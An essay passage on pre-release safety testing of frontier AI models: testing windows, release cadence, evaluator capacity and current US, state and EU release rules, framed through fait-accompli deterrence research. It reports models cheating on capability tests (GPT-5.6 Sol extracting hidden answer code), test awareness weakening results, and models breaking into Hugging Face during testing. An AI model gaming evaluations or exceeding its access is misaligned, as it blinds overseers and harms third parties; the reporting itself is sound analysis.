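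Survey experiments have tested the first point. Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave asked 1,200 people, recruited online, to compare five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, randomly varying 15 features of the scenarios. They reported how each feature changed support for American intervention in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018).

| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
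|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | No US troops | about +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No US troops | about +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | about +5 |
| Intervention has roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | about −6 |
| Intervention will probably fail | Almost certain success | about −15 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | about −17 |

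Nobody had attacked the American troops in these scenarios, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of their deaths. Two later experiments in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) described attacks on the troops themselves. Support for escalation rose only modestly, and the pattern looked more like a wish for revenge than concern for the country's reputation.

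Other experiments found stronger reactions. Reiter and Poast describe one by Michael Tomz in which subjects read that a president had threatened to drive out an invader and then done nothing. Subjects disapproved more if they also read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns got a similar result in Britain with a scenario in which four pilots died. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that people become more resolved after a provocation, and suggestive evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation are the reasons.

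These results can be reconciled, because people can be angry about the deaths, and angrier still with a leader who made an empty threat, without wanting a war they expect to lose. But all the subjects were reacting to invented scenarios, and a government that had just lost soldiers might act before it knew what the public thought.

Altman views tripwires more favorably, as often the best tool against faits accomplis, though he warns that placing one can itself be a provocation. Most land grabs after 1990 took place where there was no garrison, which gives him some support. According to Colas, this may be because soldiers deter seizures, or because they tend to be stationed on land valuable enough to defend anyway.

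Part of the disagreement is about scale. Fifty soldiers would make no difference to an invasion of Poland, but they might hold off a landing party on an uninhabited island, in which case they aren't a tripwire in Reiter and Poast's sense.

### When help arrives

Reiter and Poast's historical cases may be more useful as evidence about timing. In March 1949 North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September most of the Americans had left, and North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained.

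Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him that it would be over within days. He told Kim that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses". After the invasion, he heard that American bombers had been shot down. The deaths were supposed to trigger a wider war, but he took them as a reason to urge Kim to go faster.

In January 1950 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter that seemed to leave South Korea out. Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, and Stalin went on worrying about American intervention for months afterwards. This is evidence against the rival explanation that Stalin had concluded the Americans wouldn't fight at all. Reiter and Poast don't claim that the troop withdrawal alone caused the invasion. Between Stalin's two decisions, the Soviet Union also tested an atomic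 bomb and the Communists won the civil war in China.

American ground troops were fighting in Korea within two weeks of the invasion, fast enough to stop the North from conquering the South. The prospect of American intervention hadn't deterred the attack, because Stalin expected a slower response. To deter an attack, a defender that can respond quickly also has to convince the challenger of this in advance.

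German planning before 1914 supports the same conclusion. The army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, expected Britain to enter the war eventually, but too late to save Belgium. He needed Belgium because he thought attacking France directly would lose him three months. The Belgian chief of staff estimated that defending the fortress city of Liège would take 60,000 troops. Only 25,000 were there when the Germans attacked, and the city fell two days behind the German schedule. Reiter and Poast conclude that a substantial British force in Belgium would have deterred Germany, but a token force wouldn't have. Nobody can test that, but German records show that generals asked when the British would arrive as well as whether they would.

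A slow response can still reverse a fait accompli. Britain's fleet took weeks to reach the Falklands, but Argentina hadn't made the islands too difficult to retake in that time, and British forces recaptured them. Argentina had misjudged British will and hadn't expected the navy to come.

A fast response has dangers of its own. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) see some indication that crises are most volatile early on, when neither side is clear about the other's red lines. A defender can reduce this danger by responding without attacking. Altman suggests that if China took only the largest of the disputed Senkaku Islands, Japan might occupy the smaller ones. China would then have to decide whether to start shooting, and *Salami Tactics* advises defenders to leave that decision to the other side.

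### Stretched definitions and missing cases

Whether Korea and Belgium count as evidence depends on how one defines a fait accompli. Under Altman's coding, neither was one, because North Korea wanted the whole of South Korea and Germany meant to overrun Belgium on the way to Paris. Reiter and Poast, however, use the term for any conquest that an attacker completes before reinforcements arrive.

Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, objects that American planners stretch the term "fait accompli" to cover a Russian invasion of the Baltic states or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, when both would be large wars against countries that would certainly fight back. A real Russian fait accompli would more likely involve a border town in Estonia or the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard.

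The remedy depends on whether the danger is labelled an invasion or a land grab. A defender facing an invasion needs enough force to stop it. For a land grab, Kofman thinks the military balance matters much less than whether the challenger believes anyone will fight for the place. A small garrison, like Sweden's on the island of Gotland, can cheaply help convince the challenger that someone will, but adding more troops soon brings diminishing returns. The finding about timing therefore rests mainly on invasions, and may be weaker for the small seizures that make up most of Altman's data.

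All of these counts also miss seizures that a challenger considered and decided against. Those usually leave nothing for a dataset to record, so the data can't show how often deterrence works. A quiet border doesn't prove that anything was deterred, either. Reiter and Poast report that Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have had nothing to deter, even though the city was for decades the standard example of a successful tripwire. Kofman argues that if large faits accomplis were a serious threat, rivals would challenge American allies more often, but rivals might also have held back because American deterrence was working.

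### From borders to AI review

The finding about gray areas probably carries over best to AI. A law that requires review before a "release" leaves room to argue over whether a limited preview or an update that gives an old model new abilities counts as one. A developer under pressure to launch will tend to find the reading that lets it proceed, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Clearer definitions would leave less room for this, but Altman warns that a clear declared policy is "no panacea", and better definitions won't help a regulator much if it never acts on them.

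Early detection matters because, according to Colas, seizures often fail when the victim responds while they are still under way. For a reviewer, the comparable period is the time before lock-in. Someone with the authority to act has to be watching during that period, because a thorough report six months later can't serve the same purpose.

The tripwire research suggests that responses meant to be automatic may not happen. A government whose soldiers have been killed can still weigh the consequences and do nothing, and a regulator that has promised to recall any unsafe model can likewise reconsider when customers complain. A legal standstill that applies by default would depend less on anyone's resolve. It would work more like the larger forces that Reiter and Poast favour, which can delay an attack until help arrives.

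Altman found that only one island seizure in 36 led to war, but that rate can't be used to estimate how often a regulator would let an unsafe model stay deployed, because the regulator isn't weighing a war. Product teams whose careers depend on launches might resemble the ambitious officers in Altman and Lee's account, but showing this would require evidence from inside the companies. Territory also stays in place, so Britain could recover all of the Falklands after ten weeks, whereas no developer could recover every copy of an open-weight model after release.

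## How long evaluators get and how often models are released

The developer of a frontier model usually decides how long evaluators have to test it. Developers don't always disclose this period, but there are enough figures to compare it with the time evaluators need and the time until the next model is released.

### Disclosed testing windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists how long evaluators had access to models, as disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual entries may contain errors.

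Later figures come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) for 10 business days each. It did not report how long it tested Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026) or GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

The table combines these figures. "UK institute" means the AI Security Institute, and CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last column gives each period in weekdays.

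| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed period | Weekdays, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch; access not stated | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates | 50 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
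| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11–15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Under a week | Up to 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 |
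| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | METR | Not stated | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
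| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

Evaluators get much less time than they did with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the time hasn't shrunk steadily since then. METR had six days with o1-preview, a week with GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5, and about two weeks with each later model for which a figure exists. The UK institute's time did shrink, from eight days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6. In September 2026 it got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Another evaluator had 10 business days with that model.

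These figures may not be typical. As miclchen points out, the list leaves out many models that had outside testing of undisclosed length. It's hard to guess which way this biases the figures, since developers have more reason to publicize a long window and evaluators have more reason to complain about a short one. Google DeepMind's only entry, for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, is "a number of weeks".

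Evaluators may have less time for testing than their access period suggests. An evaluator that gets a model seven days before launch may need to finish several days early for its results to affect anything. It may also be testing a different version from the one released. METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they date from 23 September, 47 days earlier, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

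The evaluators in the table also did different jobs. SecureBio ran biology and biosecurity tests on GPT-5.5. For Opus 5.5, METR used five tasks to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and didn't try to assess its alignment. For Mythos 5.1, METR ran some tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Ten business days was enough for this work, but METR called the result preliminary.

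### How long a proper test takes

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days (28 calendar days) appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems, but describes that much time only as "often necessary".

None of the periods in the table since the start of 2025 is as long as the EU figure. GPT-5's comes closest. METR first received a version of the model on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, but it evaluated the model for three weeks, and miclchen couldn't establish whether METR kept access until launch. METR's recent windows are half the EU figure, and the UK institute's three days with Opus 4.6 were less than a sixth of it.

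Why a test should take four weeks is clearer from the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute wrote before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It described three tiers of testing:

- **Light** tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- **Standard** tests add manual work, such as finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and take one to two weeks.
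- **Elevated** tests can take several weeks. Experts probe the model at length, and the institute may also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and without it.

A worrying result at one tier of testing triggers the next, which can't start until the one before has finished. A harmless model might therefore need only a week or two, while a dangerous one could need more than a month. A fixed window is most likely to be too short for the models that most need study. Three working days might be enough to run the light tests, but hardly enough to check and report the results. The institute also didn't know how often a light test would miss something that a longer one would catch.

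The tiers were the institute's ideal rather than its settled practice, and better automation may have shortened them since. But they allow a numerical comparison of response time with window and lock-in time. Suppose a full test takes 28 days and a reviewer could act on the result immediately. With a 14-day window, the test finishes two weeks after launch, so the release has to stay reversible for at least two weeks. With a window of three working days, it has to stay reversible for more than three weeks. For an open-weight model, the full 28-day test would have to be finished before launch.

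### What short windows cost

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. Apollo decided it needed to develop further experiments, which it expected to take significant time, and gave no formal assessment. A reader who saw only that Apollo had tested the model might have wrongly assumed that it had reached a conclusion about the model's safety.

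Anthropic also ran its own tests of Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the company's most comprehensive safety evaluation up to then, with tests on several versions during training. Some of the work continued after the launch. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by the model five days later and was still correcting benchmark scores on 6 March, though the corrections were tiny.

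On 12 March, 35 days after the release, METR (2026) published a review of the sabotage report. METR noted some misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, suspected that there was more, and worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. But the behaviour was of low severity, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. More time before launch might have revealed these problems earlier, though nothing in the review suggests that Anthropic should have stopped the release.

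The best evidence that a longer window can matter comes from an older model, GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises the accounts of eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers. Testers had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. Every window in the table since GPT-4o was shorter than that. However, testers in 2023 were working out what to look for as they went along, and they now start with ready-made tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. One complaint was that testers would have less than a week with o3, but METR's work on o3 and o4-mini lasted at least 15 days, so testers had different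 experiences even at one company.

In July 2026, some testers again complained that they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers also often share one access point with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. Suppose the developer allows 1,000 test runs a day and four evaluators share them equally. A 5,000-run test that would take one evaluator five days alone would then take each of them 20. The developer could truthfully report that it had given all four evaluators two weeks of access, even though none of them had enough runs to finish the test.

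Axios didn't say who these testers were or how many there were, but it did name Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, who blamed short windows and limited access on testing being voluntary. He said evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator in that position may accept a short window without protest, which would make testing conditions look better in the public record than they are.

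### When more days would not be enough

Models have also become harder to test, which lengthens the response time even if the window stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 already acknowledged that it was getting harder to confidently rule out dangerous capabilities. Scores below certain thresholds would have let Anthropic easily conclude that the model couldn't do a junior researcher's work, but the model had roughly reached those thresholds. The company therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do that work.

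By June 2026, METR could no longer put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no previously tested public model had. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident answer would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. Harder tests are slow and expensive. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a realistic hacking test would require buying details of unknown software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. For a test built on ten flaws, those details alone would cost $500,000 to $1 million.

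GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating. METR tried to measure its *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with these attempts:

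| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tests measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. Running the same tasks for another month would have produced more cheating and the same three results. More time would have helped only if METR had used it to build tasks that were harder to cheat on.

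Some evaluators think testing should begin before the run-up to a public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues for this because a misaligned and capable model could do harm during training or internal tests. Axios mentions a recent example in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. This is a good argument for starting earlier, but evaluators still need time just before release. Misuse by the public begins at release, and tests of a version from the middle of training don't cover the final model or its safeguards.

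### American testers first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The reported request partly explains the UK institute's loss of access. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House reportedly wanted to ensure American systems were secure before it let partners have the models. Stan (2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

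On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies didn't immediately comment on either report, so both depend on the newspapers' sources. The request may not account for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released more than three weeks before Politico's story. The reversal permits developers to share their models with the institute but doesn't require them to.

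Testing a model in turn can leave the second reviewer with little time, because developers rarely move a launch date. Suppose a developer hands over a model 30 days before launch. If American and British testers work in parallel, both get 30 days. If the Americans go first and take 20 days, the British get 10, and if the Americans take all 30, the British start on launch day. Giving each of them 30 days in turn would delay the launch by a month, which the developer would have good reason to resist.

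Late access reduces both testing time and the chance to improve safeguards before release. In earlier tests, the institute's staff tried to get around early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and the company changed its defences in response. An evaluator who starts after launch can still find a weakness, as eWeek points out, but the developer can no longer fix it before anyone uses the model.

### How often models arrive

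In early 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that even Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days. The release dates support his point about frequency. Leaving aside smaller models, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, with gaps of 56 and 73 days.

The gaps then got shorter. The next table lists Anthropic's main models from late May to November 2026, with dates from its announcements and system cards or the accompanying METR summaries.

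| Model | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 48 |

The average gap between releases is 27.5 days, just under the 28 calendar days that a 20-business-day test takes. An evaluation team that fully tested each of these models would have had no time to test any other developer's models.

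Not every model needs a full test, though. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 each place the new model at or below the level of an existing Anthropic model. Opus 5.5 performs about as well as Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Fable 5.1 is the generally available version of Mythos 5.1. The gaps between the three Mythos models are 84 and 69 days, which would leave a single team plenty of time if it tested only those. But evaluators would then have to rely on the developer to say which models are new enough to matter, or run at least a light test on all of them. A cheaper model with no new capabilities can also have new faults in its safeguards.

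OpenAI's record is patchier. METR's list of its evaluation reports has four entries for OpenAI models released in 2025, dated 27 February, 16 April, 7 August and 19 November, an average of one every 88 days. GPT-5.2 followed in December, GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in June, or roughly one every two months. The list omits models that METR didn't test, so OpenAI may have sped up less than this comparison suggests.

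Releases also bunch together. In November 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 19th, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on the 24th. At its release, Opus 4.5 ranked second among the 148 models tracked by the research group Epoch AI. It has since dropped to 61st of 240, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

Release dates don't show how much each model improves on the last. If a developer's models began to improve twice as fast, a 28-day test would span as much progress as a 56-day test had before, and evaluators would have to assess a bigger step each time even if the release dates stayed the same. AI that helps with research could cause such a speed-up, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this was happening at the company. Outsiders can't fully check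 METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, so researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

### Six models in 90 days

Even if every developer granted 20 business days, evaluators would need enough people to use them. Suppose six frontier models arrive in 90 days and each needs one team for 28 days. That comes to

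6 × 28 = 168 team-days

One team can supply only 90 team-days, so by the end of the quarter it would have finished three models and started a fourth, with 78 team-days of work left. If the next quarter brought six more models, the backlog would double. At least two teams are needed. Two can supply 180 team-days and would be busy 93% of the time.

Two teams are enough only if the models' arrivals are spread out. With one every 15 days, each team gets a new model every 30 days and has two days to spare between tests. But suppose that three arrive on days 0, 3 and 6, much as in November 2025, and that each developer launches 28 days after handing its model over. The two teams take the first two models. The third has to wait until day 28, when the first team is free, which leaves six days for testing before its developer launches on day 34.

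A team that can judge whether a model helps with virology can't take over a hacking test when the hacking team falls behind, so the calculation applies separately to each speciality.

In the United States, a single office does much of this work. The Next Web reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department early access to their models, and that the office evaluating them has fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority. That is enough people for more than two teams, but the five developers can still choose their launch dates without regard to one another. If the office couldn't form another team, it could still clear the queue by cutting each test to 14 days, the same time METR got for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. That would reduce the work to 84 team-days and let one team handle all six models.

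## What current rules require before release

Developers can usually choose when to launch because the law seldom makes them wait for a reviewer's decision. Most rules for frontier models require a developer to adopt a safety policy, publish a report or notify an agency. The table shows what must happen before release, what can wait until afterward, and who can refuse a release.

| Rule | Before release | At release or later | Who can refuse a release on safety grounds |
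|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get the model | Nothing | Nobody, under the order |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Transparency report, at the latest on release; incident reports within 15 days | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus registration of the company | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Nobody |
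| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notice to the Commission; under the code, a risk assessment and usually outside evaluation | Model report by launch, or up to 15 business days later | Nobody in advance; the Commission can demand a withdrawal afterwards |
| China's generative AI rules | Security assessment and filing, for most public chatbots | Updates to the filing | The internet regulator |
| OpenAI's own policy | Internal safety review at each stage | System card | The company and a committee of its foundation's board |
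| Anthropic's own policy | Internal risk assessment | System card and periodic risk reports | The company |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers.

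The classified process measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Because the test concerns hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't obviously be covered.

The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can help officials choose the trusted partners who will receive it after a government review of up to 30 days. Under the order, those 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from public release as news reports often say. The order doesn't set how long partners must have the model before its public release.

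No developer has to do any of this. Section 3(c) states that the section doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so neither a developer contesting a delay nor a member of the public demanding a review could rely on it.

Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under section 3, not their powers under other laws. The same month, officials used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its strongest models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, while the rest of section 3 sets up the measurement tools such an agency would need.

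According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the voluntary review could fail if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it doesn't guarantee agencies more testers.

### How 90 days became 30

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed a much longer review. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of five technology companies to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on industry concerns that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump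 told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

The final order cut the review window before release to 30 days, from 90 in the leaked draft. The review was voluntary in both versions, and both contained the same disclaimer about licensing.

The cut may be smaller than it looks, because the two periods don't seem to end at the same point. The draft's window ran until public release, while the final order's 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. The partner stage for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a two-week partner stage, officials would have 44 days with the model before public release, provided they kept their access during the partner stage.

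A shorter window also reduces the number of reviews under way at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite policy analyst Neil Chilson, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, six models would be under review at once with 90-day reviews, compared with two with 30-day reviews. A government office with few testers might learn more from studying two models properly than from dividing its time among six.

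### The framework that only participants have seen

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went through it at a closed meeting, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the framework may not have been complete.

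The White House told the companies that it wouldn't publish the framework document, so outsiders know about it mainly from leaks to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Several kinds of official would take part, with no single agency in charge.

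Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then see nearly the same version as customers, but developers would have less time to fix any problems the testers found.

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly avoids restricting them after release. Yet review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall the copies. A government worried about losing ground to China may still prefer this arrangement, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models and a voluntary American review wouldn't slow those developers down.

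The order classifies the testing process and the threshold, but not the framework itself (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to defend, because developers could train their models to pass published ones. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the review with export controls. Under those controls, the government has long kept its assessment methods secret but published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them. She wants the same for AI, along with written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal.

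De Mooy also asks what happens if the 30 days run out without a response from the reviewer, which the order does not specify. If the developer can then go ahead, a slow reviewer loses its chance to object, but if the developer should keep waiting, a voluntary 30-day review could last much longer.

Secrecy might also discourage developers from participating. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. Tarar's bargaining model predicts a similar result, since developers have little reason to trust rules they haven't read.

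In September, a coalition of more than 25 members asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan reports that the coalition, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy favours the largest laboratories. Five Democratic senators had already written to ask for the criteria. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. An analyst quoted by 高 called it soft compliance, because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

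That description fits the few cases in which officials intervened better than it fits the order's text. A developer that released a covered model without offering it for review would break no rule in the order. The developer would have to guess whether the administration would use some other power, and the administration would have to make that decision after customers had started using the model.

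### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

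*California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report therefore doesn't have to come out before the model. It must give the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by reporting that none were.

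To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Use by the developer's own staff doesn't count, nor does giving an outsider the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A preview for 50 selected customers would count if they were using the model for their work, but a developer that described the preview as an evaluation could argue that the duty to publish hadn't begun.

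SB 53 does restrict release indirectly. A large developer has to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, so if the framework forbids releasing a certain kind of model without particular safeguards, that promise becomes a legal duty. But the developer can change the framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change with reasons. Suppose a framework requires outside experts to test a model's defences against biological misuse. On a plain reading, the developer could delete that condition on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. The transparency report couldn't legally be misleading about the tests, so an attentive reader might notice that they were missing, but the model would already be in use.

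Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. At Anthropic's recent pace of one main model every 27.5 days, a single quarterly summary could cover three models the company had already released.

New York came closer to setting a real condition. As Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an annual independent audit. Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the March 2026 amendments removed both provisions. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones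 to $1 million and $3 million, compared with California's cap of $1 million per violation.

Even the original prohibition wouldn't have made developers wait for an outside decision before releasing a model. Each company would have judged the risk itself, though a court might have disagreed later. But releasing a dangerous model would have broken the law. Under the amended act, a developer can release the same model and still comply if it follows its own framework and reports honestly.

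The amended act does set one precondition. New York State Senate (2026) bill 8828 bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement, which normally lasts two years, identifies the company, its owners and its contacts but doesn't describe a model's risks. The bill gives the regulator no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so a developer that ignored the requirement for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the costs.

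New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Registration is open, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The oversight office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, made its first full-time hire only in September. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) adds that Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office can write rules to implement the act and add reporting requirements, but these powers fall well short of the power to approve releases.

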